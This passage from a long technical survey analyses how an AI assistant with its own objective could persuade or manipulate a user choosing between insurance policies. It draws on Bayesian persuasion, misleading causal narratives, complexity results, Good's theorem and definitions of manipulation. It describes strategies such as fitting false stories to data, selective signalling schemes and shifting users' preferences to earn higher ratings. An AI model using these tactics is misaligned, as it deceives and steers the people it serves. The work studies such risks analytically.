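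Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that deciders, unlike careful reasoners, don't ask how plausible a sudden change was in the first place or how many other turning points the persuader could have picked. They also assume that deciders never come up with models of their own and don't distrust a model because its source is biased. These are strong assumptions, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main results survive if deciders demand a better fit from biased persuaders, or average over models instead of picking one.

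### How far a story can move someone

A good fit limits what a story can achieve. If a model makes the data unsurprising, the data give the decider little reason to change their mind. In the insurance example, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.3 times the probability of the data when A is better, divided by the fit. Since that probability cannot exceed 1,

posterior ≤ 0.3 / fit

A story that raises the user's probability to 0.5 can have a fit of at most 0.6, and one that raises it to 0.9 can have a fit of at most 0.33.

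This sometimes protects the user. Policy A fails the check described earlier with probability 0.62, so the true account of a failure has a fit of 0.62. A rival story has to fit at least as well, so it can raise the probability that A is better to at most 0.48, and the user stays with B.

More data can remove the protection. Suppose A fails the first two of three independent checks of the same kind and passes the third. The assistant says the first two covered an old version of the policy, which was bound to fail, so only the third counts.

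| | True model | Assistant's story |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of these three results | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Probability that A is better | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| User's choice | B | A |

The user switches to A, although B is better nine times in ten. Any particular sequence of results becomes less probable as it gets longer, so the true model fits worse and a false one can more easily fit better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam add that a longer history gives the persuader more chances to claim that something changed, though data that allow only one interpretation still limit what the persuader can claim.

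The user could get some protection by asking the assistant, before the checks, which of them would count, because the assistant could then no longer fit its story to the results. An assistant that talks to each user privately has a further advantage, because it can choose a story that fits each user's prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give examples in which a persuader can win over two people with separate messages but not with a single public one.

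### Stories about causes

The economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler, in *A Model of Competing Narratives* (2020), represent a narrative as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. People use real data to estimate the strength of each arrow, then use the diagram to predict what a policy would do. Their prediction can be wrong even when every number is accurate.

Suppose that each policy has half the customers and that 10% of homes have a leak each year under either policy. The insurers issue safety certificates to 90% of A's customers and 10% of B's, and seldom certify a home that leaks. As a result, 5% of certified homes leak, compared with 15% of the others. The assistant tells the user that policy A leads to a certificate and that a certificate leads to fewer leaks. On this account, the user should expect leaks in

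0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%

of homes with policy A, and by the same calculation in 14% of homes with policy B. The second arrow points the wrong way, since leaks prevent certificates. Comparing the leak rates of the two policies directly would expose the mistake, but the user has to think of doing so.

Eliaz and Spiegler assume that the public favours hopeful narratives, which promise a good outcome if people adopt the right policy. Such a public would prefer the story about certificates to the accurate account, under which changing insurer does nothing about leaks. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's decider instead chooses the story that best fits the data, so the two theories can predict that different stories will win.

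### Different descriptions of the same choice

A persuader may not even need a story. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) recounts Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical.

AI safety researchers have discussed an extreme version of this, in which an AI system asks a person which of two outcomes is better and can choose among many logically equivalent descriptions, from a paragraph to a ten-volume encyclopedia. The researchers assume that, for any two outcomes, some description leads the person to pick the first and another leads them to pick the second. The answers then show only which description the system chose, and it is hard to see what it would mean for the person to prefer either outcome. The model therefore needs a standard for fair descriptions.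 One suggestion is to supply examples of exchanges that people agree are honest and informative, along with examples of bad ones, although people find it harder to agree as the choices become more abstract.

One reply is that manipulative descriptions may be rare. Perhaps a randomly chosen description is unlikely to be manipulative, and perhaps a program with little computing power, asked to rewrite a description, would seldom produce a manipulative one. A formal version considers a system that chooses at random among n possible actions at each step, so that it produces any particular sequence of k actions with probability 1/nᵏ. The sum of these probabilities over all manipulative sequences must be below some small limit. With ten possible actions and a limit of 0.001, for example, there can be at most nine manipulative sequences of four actions.

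If the assumption is true, it protects people from accidental manipulation. It gives little protection against a system that searches for a description that will lead them to a particular answer, unless that search is difficult. People also reason badly when nobody is manipulating them, so an ordinary description does not guarantee an accurate answer.

### The cost of finding a persuasive message

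Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, tried to measure how expensive such a search is. His persuader has a list of true facts, each of which rules out some of the ways the world might be, and wants to raise the decider's probability for a claim E to some threshold p. The problem is to determine whether any selection R of the facts achieves this:

P(E | R) = P(E and every fact in R) / P(every fact in R) ≥ p

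The decider takes the selected facts at face value, unlike Grossman's apple buyers, and does not ask why the persuader left the others out.

The search can be hard because the effect of a fact depends on which others accompany it. Suppose policy A is better in three of ten equally likely situations. One fact holds in four situations, including only one of those three, so learning it alone lowers the probability that A is better from 0.3 to 0.25. A second fact has the same effect on its own. But if both facts hold in only one situation, and A is better in that situation, the two facts together prove that A is better.

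Wojtowicz claimed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that it is both in the class NP and NP-hard. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Checking a selection of facts takes only some arithmetic, so the harder part is proving that the problem is NP-hard. Wojtowicz tried to show that a fast method for persuasion would also solve exact cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete. In exact cover, the task is to pick sets from a collection so that together they contain every item exactly once.

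Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found that the proof fails. It treats the condition that no item belongs to all the chosen sets as equivalent to the condition that no item belongs to more than one of them. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} meet the first condition but not the second, since each pair shares an item.

The proof also sets the threshold at 1, which means the persuader has to make the claim certain. Grastien shows that this case is easy. Every fact is true, so adding facts never rules out the actual world and can only rule out more of the alternatives. If any selection of facts makes the claim certain, the complete list does too, so the persuader can state everything and see whether that is enough.

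Grastien's own proof uses a threshold slightly above one half. In a small case built by his method, the claim is that policy A is better, which is true in 70 of 189 equally likely possibilities. Of the 119 unfavourable possibilities, 56 involve one of four potential problems with A, with 14 for each problem. Fact 1 rules out problems 1 and 2, fact 2 rules out problems 3 and 4, and fact 3 rules out problems 2, 3 and 4. Each fact also rules out one favourable possibility for every problem it rules out, and no two facts rule out the same favourable possibility.

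| Facts stated | Favourable possibilities left | Unfavourable possibilities left | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 119 | 0.370 |
| 3 | 67 | 77 | 0.465 |
| 1 and 3 | 65 | 63 | 0.508 |
| 1 and 2 | 66 | 63 | 0.512 |
| All three | 63 | 63 | 0.500 |

The threshold is 66/129, or about 0.512, and only facts 1 and 2 together reach it. The persuader has to rule out every problem while losing as few favourable possibilities as it can, so it must rule out each problem exactly once. The winning selection is therefore an exact cover of the four problems. Any exact cover problem can be translated in this way, so a fast method for persuasion would also solve every exact cover problem quickly.

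Wojtowicz posted a revised version in September 2025, a few weeks after the date of Grastien's note, and still writes in the abstract that "a novel proof" establishes the result. The result is correct for thresholds in general, but Grastien supplied the argument that supports it.

### What hardness does and does not imply

If persuasion is NP-hard, no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt this, but no one has proved or disproved it.

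Wojtowicz goes further and writes that the computation needed for persuasion can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of facts. Trying every selection does take exponential time, since 30 facts allow over a billion selections. But NP-hardness does not rule out methods whose running time grows faster than any fixed power of the number of facts but slower than exponentially. The usual reason for expecting exponential growth was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, requires exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation does not make persuasion easy, because a method can avoid exponential growth and still be far too slow to use.

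Grastien's proof also does not show that it is hard to be almost as persuasive as possible. In the cases he constructs, stating every fact brings the probability to exactly one half. The threshold is above one half by less than 1/(4(2n + 1)), where n is the number of potential problems. For 100 problems, the difference is about a tenth of a percentage point. A user who switches policies at one half would already be indifferent after hearing every fact, so the assistant would gain very little by searching for the perfect selection.

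Other cases are easy. In one that Wojtowicz mentions, a persuader wants to make an average look high, and the available facts are independent measurements scattered around it in a bell curve. The persuader can simply report the highest ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015), by Dughmi and Xu, shows that the problem can also be hard for a persuader who commits to a signalling scheme. When the decider's options have independent payoffs with different distributions, calculating the most such a persuader can expect to gain is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

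Wojtowicz argues that because arguments are harder to find than to check, people accept other people's arguments instead of working out their own, and litigation takes a lot of skilled labour. Both explanations are plausible, although everyday arguments may not resemble the worst cases. The decider can check that the stated facts support the claim, but can't judge whether they were selected fairly without knowing the facts that the persuader left out.

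Wojtowicz's definition doesn't distinguish misleading selections from fair ones, so an honest adviser looking for a short, convincing case faces the same problem as a dishonest one. The result therefore gives little support to the hope that manipulation is especially difficult.

### Persuaders and deciders who anticipate each other

Wojtowicz's decider does not think about the persuader's motives. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one or both parties do think about the other. Tiglath-Pileser was an Assyrian king whose annals describe burning a grain field as conquering a whole territory. The historian Baruch Halpern's rule for reading such texts is to ask what the king must have done, at minimum, to make the claim. The rule assumes that the king could not invent a campaign from nothing, because his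 audience knew too much.

Their model contains a set of possible states, the favourable states that the persuader wants the decider to believe in, and a relation that lists what the persuader might declare in each true state. The persuader declares the truth if it is favourable, and otherwise declares either a favourable state that the relation allows or the truth. The idea generalises work by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, whose persuaders can find a lie only with the help of the rules they have to satisfy.

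Suppose policy A may be excellent, decent, poor or terrible for the user, and the assistant wants the user to believe that it is excellent or decent. An assistant that does not think ahead can pass off a poor policy as decent, but admits that a terrible policy is terrible. The user draws a conclusion about which states are possible. If the conclusion includes the truth, the user gets 1 divided by the number of states in it; otherwise the user gets 0. The assistant gets the share of those states that are favourable. When the policy is in fact poor, the results are as follows:

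| Who thinks strategically | Assistant declares | User concludes | Assistant's payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Decent | Decent | 1 | 0 |
| Only the assistant | Decent or excellent | Whatever the assistant declared | 1 | 0 |
| Only the user | Decent | Decent or poor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both, but the user thinks the assistant does not | Excellent | Excellent | 1 | 0 |

A user who allows for exaggeration does better than a trusting one, but only until the assistant learns that the user is doing this. The assistant then says the policy is excellent, and the user believes it because the kind of assistant the user expects would say that only about an excellent policy.

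Conradie and colleagues add a fifth case, in which the user also sees through this. The assistant would call the policy excellent whatever the truth, so the user learns nothing from the word, much as in cheap talk. They conclude that the decider can then identify the true state only if no declaration would help the persuader.

In a longer conversation, the user has to work out how the assistant distorts the truth, and the assistant can influence what the user infers. Conradie and colleagues compare this to a conjurer who lets the audience suspect the wrong trick. An assistant that obviously understated policy A's price might lead the user to discount its remarks about price and trust its remarks about cover.

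### Whether preferences stay fixed

All these deciders have fixed utilities, however badly they reason, but Kanwal and Tran argue that people don't. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary urges to lasting values, and cite evidence that preferences change with age, with hunger and as the moment of choice approaches. For example, someone may plan to wait for a larger reward but take a smaller one once it is immediately available. People also give different answers depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. After a choice, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less than they did before.

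Some of this evidence is compatible with fixed preferences. If a user's answer depends on the wording of a question, the user may have misunderstood one of the versions. Kanwal and Tran cite work that attributes the effect of choosing to learning and inference, so even this effect could be partly a change of belief. That work finds the effect mostly where the initial preference was weak or uncertain, but weak preferences are common. A user who has never had to weigh a lower premium against flood cover may only decide how much each matters during the conversation, with the assistant's help.

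Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), study what goes wrong when designers wrongly assume that preferences are fixed. In their models, a person's reward function (here, the equivalent of a utility function) can change over time, and the AI system's actions can affect it. Suppose a user values policy B at 1 and policy A at 0. After months of conversation about saving money, the same user values B at 0 and A at 2. By the original preferences, the assistant should have left the user's preferences alone and recommended B. But if the developer trains it on satisfaction ratings collected at the end, it gets higher ratings by changing the user's preferences and then recommending A. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment methods can reward such influence without anyone intending it.

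Designing a system to assume that preferences never change does not prevent this either. In Stuart Armstrong's *Heroin model*, an AI system can force heroin on a person or refrain, and the person then seeks heroin or avoids it. The system treats the person's preferences as a historical fact that nothing can alter, yet in practice it manipulates them. A person forced to take heroin will probably seek more, and a system that learns from behaviour could wrongly infer that the person wanted it all along.

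Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change. Each either permits influence that seems undesirable or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers govern how preferences develop, so that people endorse the changes on reflection. Designers would then have to judge which changes are acceptable, and they cannot derive that judgement from a fixed utility function. Assuming fixed preferences probably does little harm in one conversation about two insurance policies, but it is much less safe for an assistant that someone consults every day for years.

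## Whether a user with fixed preferences can lose by listening

In the insurance example, advice never made a user who understood the game worse off. This follows from a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that someone who can learn something at no cost before choosing never expects to do worse by learning it, whatever the source's motives.

### Why free information does not hurt on average

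Write μ(ω) for the user's prior probability of state ω, π(m | ω) for the probability that the assistant sends message m in that state, and u(a, ω) for what option a is then worth to the user. Let V(a, m) be the part of option a's expected utility that comes from cases where the message is m:

V(a, m) = sum over all states ω of μ(ω) × π(m | ω) × u(a, ω)

Good's result is then

sum over m of [max over a of V(a, m)] ≥ max over a of [sum over m of V(a, m)]

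The left side is the user's expected utility from listening before choosing, and the right side is the expected utility from choosing one option without listening. A user who listens can pick a different option after each message, but can also pick the option they would have chosen without listening every time. The left side is therefore never smaller.

For the check on policy A described earlier, V is 0.24 for A and 0.14 for B after a pass, and 0.06 for A and 0.56 for B after a failure. Listening is worth 0.24 + 0.56 = 0.80, while ignoring the check and choosing B is worth 0.14 + 0.56 = 0.70. Under the assistant's best committed scheme, V is 0.3 for both policies after a recommendation of A, and 0 for A and 0.4 for B after a recommendation of B. Listening is then worth 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.70, the same as ignoring the recommendation. Listening and ignoring are worth the same whenever at least one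 option is among the best after every message, as B is here.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less is just as correct relative to its own evidence. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved the more general theorem that one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker exactly when the second is equivalent to the first with noise added. Any source is therefore at least as useful as silence, which is equivalent to that source with enough noise added to remove all its information.

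### What happens when a condition fails

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the assumptions of Good's proof. The decider must be certain of updating by Bayes' rule and then choosing the best option. A compulsive loser, who updates perfectly but picks the worst option, fails this condition. Getting the message must also leave the situation unchanged. Lighting a match to check that it is dry breaks this second condition, because the test uses up the match. The condition would also fail for a user buying insurance if asking about flood cover led the insurer to raise its price.

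A more common problem is probably that the user doesn't know the persuader's rule. This is why the user in the earlier example, who trusted an assistant that always recommended A, was right 30% of the time instead of 70%. The user expected listening to be harmless, but that expectation relied on the wrong figures for π.

Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, measures the value of a message to someone like this by using the user's own beliefs to determine their choices and the true probabilities to determine what those choices are worth. Here the value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. In one of Braghieri's examples, a driver in Germany who wrongly believes they know the language takes the sign for "exit" to mean "entrance" and crashes into an oncoming car. A driver who knew they spoke no German might have stopped to look the word up.

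Braghieri shows that, with two states and two messages, the messages cannot hurt the user in any decision if the user's probability after each message lies between the true prior and the true posterior. Otherwise, they hurt the user in some decision. When policy A passes its check, the true probability that it is better rises from 0.3 to 0.63. Moving only to 0.5 is safe, but a user who moves to 0.9 has overshot the true posterior and can be hurt. Suppose A is hard to cancel, and a user who chooses it over B gains 1 if A is better and loses 3 if it is not. Choosing A then makes sense only at a probability above 0.75. The user who moves to 0.9 chooses A after every pass, which in 100 cases brings 24 gains of 1 and 14 losses of 3, a net loss of 18.

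Underreacting to a message is less dangerous. In the model used in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026), the user's belief moves only a fraction α of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. Such a user cannot lose by listening, however many states and messages there are. The option they pick is best under a mixture of the prior and the correct posterior. It is no better than their original choice under the prior, so it must be at least as good under the posterior.

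Under-reacting can even help the user, because the assistant then has to make its recommendations more reliable. If α is one half, the correct posterior has to reach 0.7 before the user's belief reaches 0.5. The table shows the results for the running example if the assistant knows how the user updates and chooses its scheme accordingly.

| How far the user's belief moves | Correct posterior needed to sell A | How often the user picks A | How often the user is right |
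|---|---|---|---|
| Half as far as it should | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| As far as it should | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| One and a half times as far as it should | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

A user whose belief moves less than 2/7 of the way never buys A, and so is again right 70% of the time. De Clippel and Zhang (*Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, 2020) likewise find that a customer with a bias against a product can be better off on average than one who reasons correctly. Pan and colleagues show that the assistant does not need to know α in advance, because it can start with recommendations that are more reliable than necessary and make them less reliable until the user refuses one. Over T interactions, the assistant's total loss from this approach grows only as fast as log log T.

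A user can also understand each message correctly but reach a wrong conclusion by misjudging how the messages are related. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, studies a persuader who sends several messages to someone who treats them as independent. Suppose policies A and B are equally likely to be better, and the assistant passes on verdicts from three reviewers, each of whom is right two times in three. When A is better, half the time all three favour A and half the time only one does. When B is better, the pattern is the same with the labels swapped. Unanimous verdicts are therefore always right and two-to-one majorities are always wrong, so a user who knew the pattern could identify the better policy every time. A user who thinks the reviewers are independent follows the majority and is wrong half the time.

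With ten messages, the persuader can mislead such a user two thirds of the time, so the user would do better by tossing a coin. Levy and colleagues prove that, with enough messages, the persuader can produce almost any belief with near certainty, whatever the true state. They present this as a worst case because the user suspects no connection at all between the messages.

Someone who knows that they make mistakes like these may have good reason not to listen. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, imagines a charming stranger at a racetrack who offers an opinion on which horse will win. Good's argument applies only to people who are certain that they will update correctly, and Neth argues that nobody should be certain of that. Suppose the assistant offers to report the check on policy A truthfully, which would raise the user's accuracy to 80%. The user sees a probability r that the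 assistant will charm them into buying A whatever the result. Their expected accuracy if they listen is

0.8 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × r

This is below 0.7 if r is more than 0.2, so a user who puts the risk above 0.2 should refuse to listen, even if they would in fact have reasoned clearly.

A user can also lose by listening if their prior is wrong. Suppose the assistant uses the 60% scheme and the user knows it exactly, but the user thinks A is better three times in ten when it is really better one time in ten. The user still follows every recommendation and is right 61% of the time, but would have been right 90% of the time by ignoring the advice. Listening did no harm by the user's own probabilities, but an onlooker who knew the correct figure would have advised against it. Neth notes that, as Good found in 1974, the argument does not extend to deciding whether someone else should receive information.

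The theorem also fails under some theories of choice. Evidential decision theory judges an act partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Skyrms gives an example based on Newcomb's problem, in which a good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. You may also take $1,000 from an open box. An evidential decision theorist takes just the closed box, but refuses a free look inside it first. This is because they would take both boxes after looking, whatever they saw, and people who take both usually find the closed one empty.

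### How much a user can gain from a misaligned assistant

Good's theorem sets a minimum for the user's expected payoff, but a self-interested assistant might still leave them much better off than silence would. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, calculate a maximum. In their model, the state of the world is a string of n bits. The user guesses every bit and gets one point for each correct guess. The assistant sees the whole string and gets one point for each bit that the user guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is right. For example, the bits could represent optional extras on an insurance policy, where 1 means that an extra is worth having and the assistant earns a commission on each sale. The assistant commits to a signalling scheme that the user knows. The running example is this model with a single bit that is 1 with probability 0.3.

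Let pᵢ be the prior probability that bit i is 1. Without advice, the user guesses the more likely value of each bit and expects to get R₀ = Σᵢ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ) bits right. Let R and S be the expected payoffs of the user and the assistant under some scheme.

The argument starts from a trade-off between these payoffs. If a bit is 0, one of the two parties gets 1 and the other gets nothing, depending on the user's guess. If a bit is 1, both get 1 when the user guesses 1, and neither gets anything when the user guesses 0. The two payoffs from a bit therefore add up to at most 1 plus its true value. Adding up over all the bits gives

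R + S ≤ n + P

where P, the sum of the pᵢ, is the expected number of bits that are 1. So if the assistant can guarantee itself a certain amount, this limits what the user can get.

Yachbes and Tardos find such an amount with a simple scheme. The assistant draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the user both strings without revealing which is the true one. Both come from the same prior, so the user considers them equally likely. If a bit is 1 in at least one of the strings, the user's probability that it is 1 is at least one half, and the user guesses 1, since ties go to the assistant. The probability of this is

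1 − (1 − pᵢ)² = 2pᵢ − pᵢ²

When pᵢ is 0.3, this is 0.51. The best scheme for a single bit reaches 0.6, but the two-string scheme works no matter how the bits are correlated.

No scheme can get the user to guess 1 on bit i with a probability above min(1, 2pᵢ), because at least half of those guesses have to be right. Let M be the sum of these limits. Since 2pᵢ − pᵢ² is always at least halfway from pᵢ to its limit, the assistant's best scheme earns it at least (M + P)/2. By the trade-off,

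R ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2 = n − (M − P)/2

The difference M − P is the sum of min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ), which is the number of mistakes that the user expects to make without advice, n − R₀. Therefore

R ≤ n − (n − R₀)/2 = (n + R₀)/2

An assistant that serves its own interests as well as it can will therefore correct at most half of the user's expected mistakes. The user can get at least half the bits right without help, so n is at most 2R₀, and R is at most (3/2)R₀.

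If the bits are independent, the user gains nothing. The assistant can treat each bit as a separate copy of the running example and reach the limit of min(1, 2pᵢ) on all of them. It then earns M, so the user gets at most n + P − M = R₀. With ten independent extras, each worth having with probability 0.3, the assistant sells six on average, and the user averages seven correct decisions with or without its advice. If the bits are nearly independent, so that every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be under independence, the user gains at most ηn.

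Correlation between bits can force the assistant to reveal more, because a message about one bit also affects the user's beliefs about the others. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six possible six-bit strings. The string 010111 has probability 0.3, 001000 and 111000 have 0.2 each, and 100110, 100011 and 100101 have 0.1 each. The assistant's scheme uses four messages, and each leaves the user with two equally likely strings.

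| Strings the user considers possible | Probability of the message | User's guess | Average number of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100101 or 100110 | 0.2 | 100111 | 5 |
| 001000 or 010111 | 0.4 | 011111 | 3.5 |
| 100011 or 111000 | 0.2 | 111011 | 4 |
| 010111 or 111000 | 0.2 | 111111 | 3.5 |

Without advice, the user expects to get 3.1 bits right, because the third bit is 1 with probability 0.4 and each of the others is 1 with probability 0.5. If the bits were independent, the assistant could get the user to guess 1 on 5.8 of them. Yachbes and Tardos prove that here it cannot get more than 5, which this scheme achieves. The user never guesses 0 when a bit is 1, so the trade-off holds exactly, and the user gets 6 + 2.9 − 5 = 3.9 bits right. The ratio to the payoff without advice is 39/31, or about 1.26. The highest possible ratio is therefore between 39/31 and 3/2, and Yachbes and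 Tardos leave its exact value open.

The figure of 3/2 is an upper limit on the user's gain, so it does not protect them from losing by listening. Their only protection is Good's theorem, which no longer applies if they misjudge the assistant's rule. In the six-bit case, a user who trusts an assistant that recommends 1 on every bit gets 2.9 right, fewer than without advice. With an honest assistant, the user would get all six right. The 3/2 figure is also optimistic, because when several schemes are equally good for the assistant, Yachbes and Tardos count the one that is best for the user. The limit applies only to an assistant that can commit to any scheme. In the running example, it holds the user's accuracy to 0.85, but with verifiable evidence the user was always right.

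### Whether steering without loss is manipulation

The assistant's best committed scheme, derived earlier, raises the share of users who choose policy A from 0 to 60% and leaves users' accuracy at 70%. On average, then, users neither gain nor lose, even though the assistant has steered them as far as it can. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

Some regulators define manipulation mainly by the harm it does. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, cite the EU's AI Act, which prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. If harm means a worse result on average than without advice, the 60% scheme is not manipulation. The advice leads 30 users in 100 to buy A when B is better, which one could call harm, but it also corrects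 the choice of another 30 who would have wrongly bought B. Nobody could tell beforehand which group a user would be in.

Silence is harder to justify as the standard of comparison. If the assistant had honestly reported what it knew, every user would have chosen correctly, so compared with honest reporting, the scheme lowers users' accuracy by 30 percentage points. It is fair to say that a salesman doesn't owe anyone free advice, but that defense of the scheme is much less convincing for an assistant that people consult because they expect it to help them.

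Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind object to relying on harm alone for practical reasons. Before releasing a model, a developer can observe how it behaves but not what will later happen to its users, and researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm in an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues therefore also count how often a model uses manipulative techniques. This count does not replace measuring effects, because they found that it did not consistently predict how much a model influenced people.

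El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulation by the means used. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine a person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation involves some harm whatever its outcome, and that rational persuasion can also end in harm. For example, someone might follow good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

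The 60% scheme exploits no bias, because the user reasons perfectly. Whether it misrepresents anything depends on how the assistant carries it out. The assistant could run a lenient test that A passes whenever it is better and in 3/7 of the other cases, and truthfully report that A passed. Or it could announce "A suits you better", which would be false half the time. The difference matters to users who do not know the scheme. Someone who hears that A passed a test can ask how strict it was, whereas someone who takes "A suits you better" at face value has no obvious question to ask. For the user who reasons perfectly, it may seem arbitrary to call only the second version manipulation, because both versions lead to the same beliefs and the same choice.

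Braghieri's definition of deception avoids this dependence on wording. A persuader deceives someone by deliberately making their beliefs less accurate. When B is better and the assistant recommends A, the user's probability that A is better rises from 0.3 to 0.5, further from the truth. But A is better for half of all the users who hear "A", so 0.5 is the right probability across that group. Braghieri treats deceived people as misinterpreting the persuader's messages, but users who know the scheme interpret them correctly.

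According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. This definition is close to the conditions of Good's theorem. A user who knows the 60% scheme understands everything except which policy is better. A user who trusts an assistant that always recommends A doesn't know that it does so, and knowing this would protect them. But hardly anyone fully understands how an AI assistant chooses its words, so even honest advice might count as manipulation under this definition. One possible test is whether the user would still act on the message after learning how the assistant chose it. Users who receive honest advice or know the 60% scheme would, but the user who trusts the assistant that always recommends A would not.

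AI safety researchers have informally discussed another test, under which a process is suspect if the persuader could have used it to convince the person of any belief, because the resulting beliefs would then have little to do with the truth. People accept a quiet conversation as a way of changing someone's mind, but not weeks of repetition and sleep deprivation, partly because the latter could make almost anyone believe almost anything. An AI system might one day achieve the same through quiet conversation, and a definition based on forbidden methods could miss this.

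The 60% scheme passes this test. When B is better, the assistant persuades the user to choose A only 3/7 of the time, and it cannot do better with a user who knows the rule. It can persuade a trusting user to choose either policy regardless of which is better, so in that case it fails. The persuader in Levy and colleagues' model fails even more clearly, since it can produce almost any belief with enough messages.

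By this test, however, an honest doctor whose patients believe everything they hear is also using a suspect process. A defender could reply that the test applies to the process, not the doctor. The patients are well informed only because the doctor is honest, and users can't count on honesty from an assistant with its own objective. The test is also weak because a persuader who can't convince people of everything may still convince them of many false things. A graded version would compare how often the user picks A when it is better with how often they pick it when it is not. With honest advice, these rates are 100% and 0%. Under the 60% scheme, they are 100% and 43%. For a trusting user whose assistant always recommends A, both are 100%.

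## Whether more rounds of discussion help the user

A user who doubts an assistant's advice will usually ask another question. In the models, another round can help the user, help only the assistant, or change nothing, depending on whether the assistant has committed to a rule, whether the user can check its claims, and how the user updates their beliefs.

### Why one round is enough under commitment

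Suppose the assistant commits to a rule for the whole conversation and already knows everything relevant that the user knows. In the first round it sends message m₁ with probability π₁(m₁ | ω), where ω is the state. In the second it sends m₂ with a probability π₂(m₂ | ω, m₁) that may depend on what it said before. If μ(ω) is the prior and the user applies Bayes' rule after each message, their final probability for ω is proportional to the left side of

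[μ(ω) × π₁(m₁ | ω)] × π₂(m₂ | ω, m₁) = μ(ω) × [π₁(m₁ | ω) × π₂(m₂ | ω, m₁)]

The right side is what the user would calculate after receiving both messages at once. The user ends up with the same beliefs and makes the same choices either way, so the assistant could do just as well by sending the whole transcript as a single message. The same argument applies to any number of rounds, so in the running example the assistant can't sell policy A to more than 60% of users.

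The assistant can lose sales by revealing too much early on. Suppose it must start with the check described earlier, which A passes in 38 cases out of 100, and those 38 users buy A. Among the 62 who see a failure, A is better for only 6, so the assistant can sell A to at most 12 of them. That makes 50 sales instead of 60, and users are right 80% of the time instead of 70%. Later messages can't remove the information from the check if the user remembers it and updates correctly.

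The proof does not cover cases like the doctor's, in which the user has private information too.

### Long conversations without commitment

Under cheap talk, the assistant must want to send each message when the time comes, so the number of rounds can matter. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) showed that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only the assistant has private information. The user then has nothing to tell the assistant, but can contribute randomness.

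A jointly controlled lottery makes this possible. The two parties each pick heads or tails and announce their picks at the same time. They continue the conversation one way if the picks match and another way if they don't. As long as one party picks at random with even odds, the chance of a match is one half whatever the other does, so neither can rig the result. For other odds, each can pick a number from 1 to 9, and they can use the remainder when the sum is divided by 9.

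A long conversation can alternate between lotteries and messages about the state. A message changes the user's beliefs, but if the assistant might send either of two messages in a given state, it must expect the same payoff from both in that state. A lottery doesn't change beliefs, because its result is independent of the state, but it can change both parties' expected payoffs. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, describes a job interview of this kind, in which an employer has to match a candidate to a task and only the candidate knows which tasks they like. The candidate does far better in a conversation with no deadline than in one with any fixed number of rounds, although the open-ended conversation always ends eventually.

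More rounds of discussion don't help the user in the running example. Forges reports a proof by Lipnowski and Ravid that extra rounds of cheap talk can't raise the best payoff of a persuader whose preferences don't depend on the state. In the example, that payoff is 0. Extra rounds can sometimes help the decider when the persuader has such preferences, but only in games where talk can change the decider's choice.

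The lottery also requires both parties to make announcements simultaneously, which most chat interfaces don't support. If they take turns, whoever speaks second can choose the result. A public random number that neither controls would solve this, but both would have to agree beforehand on what each number means.

### A two-round conversation about cover

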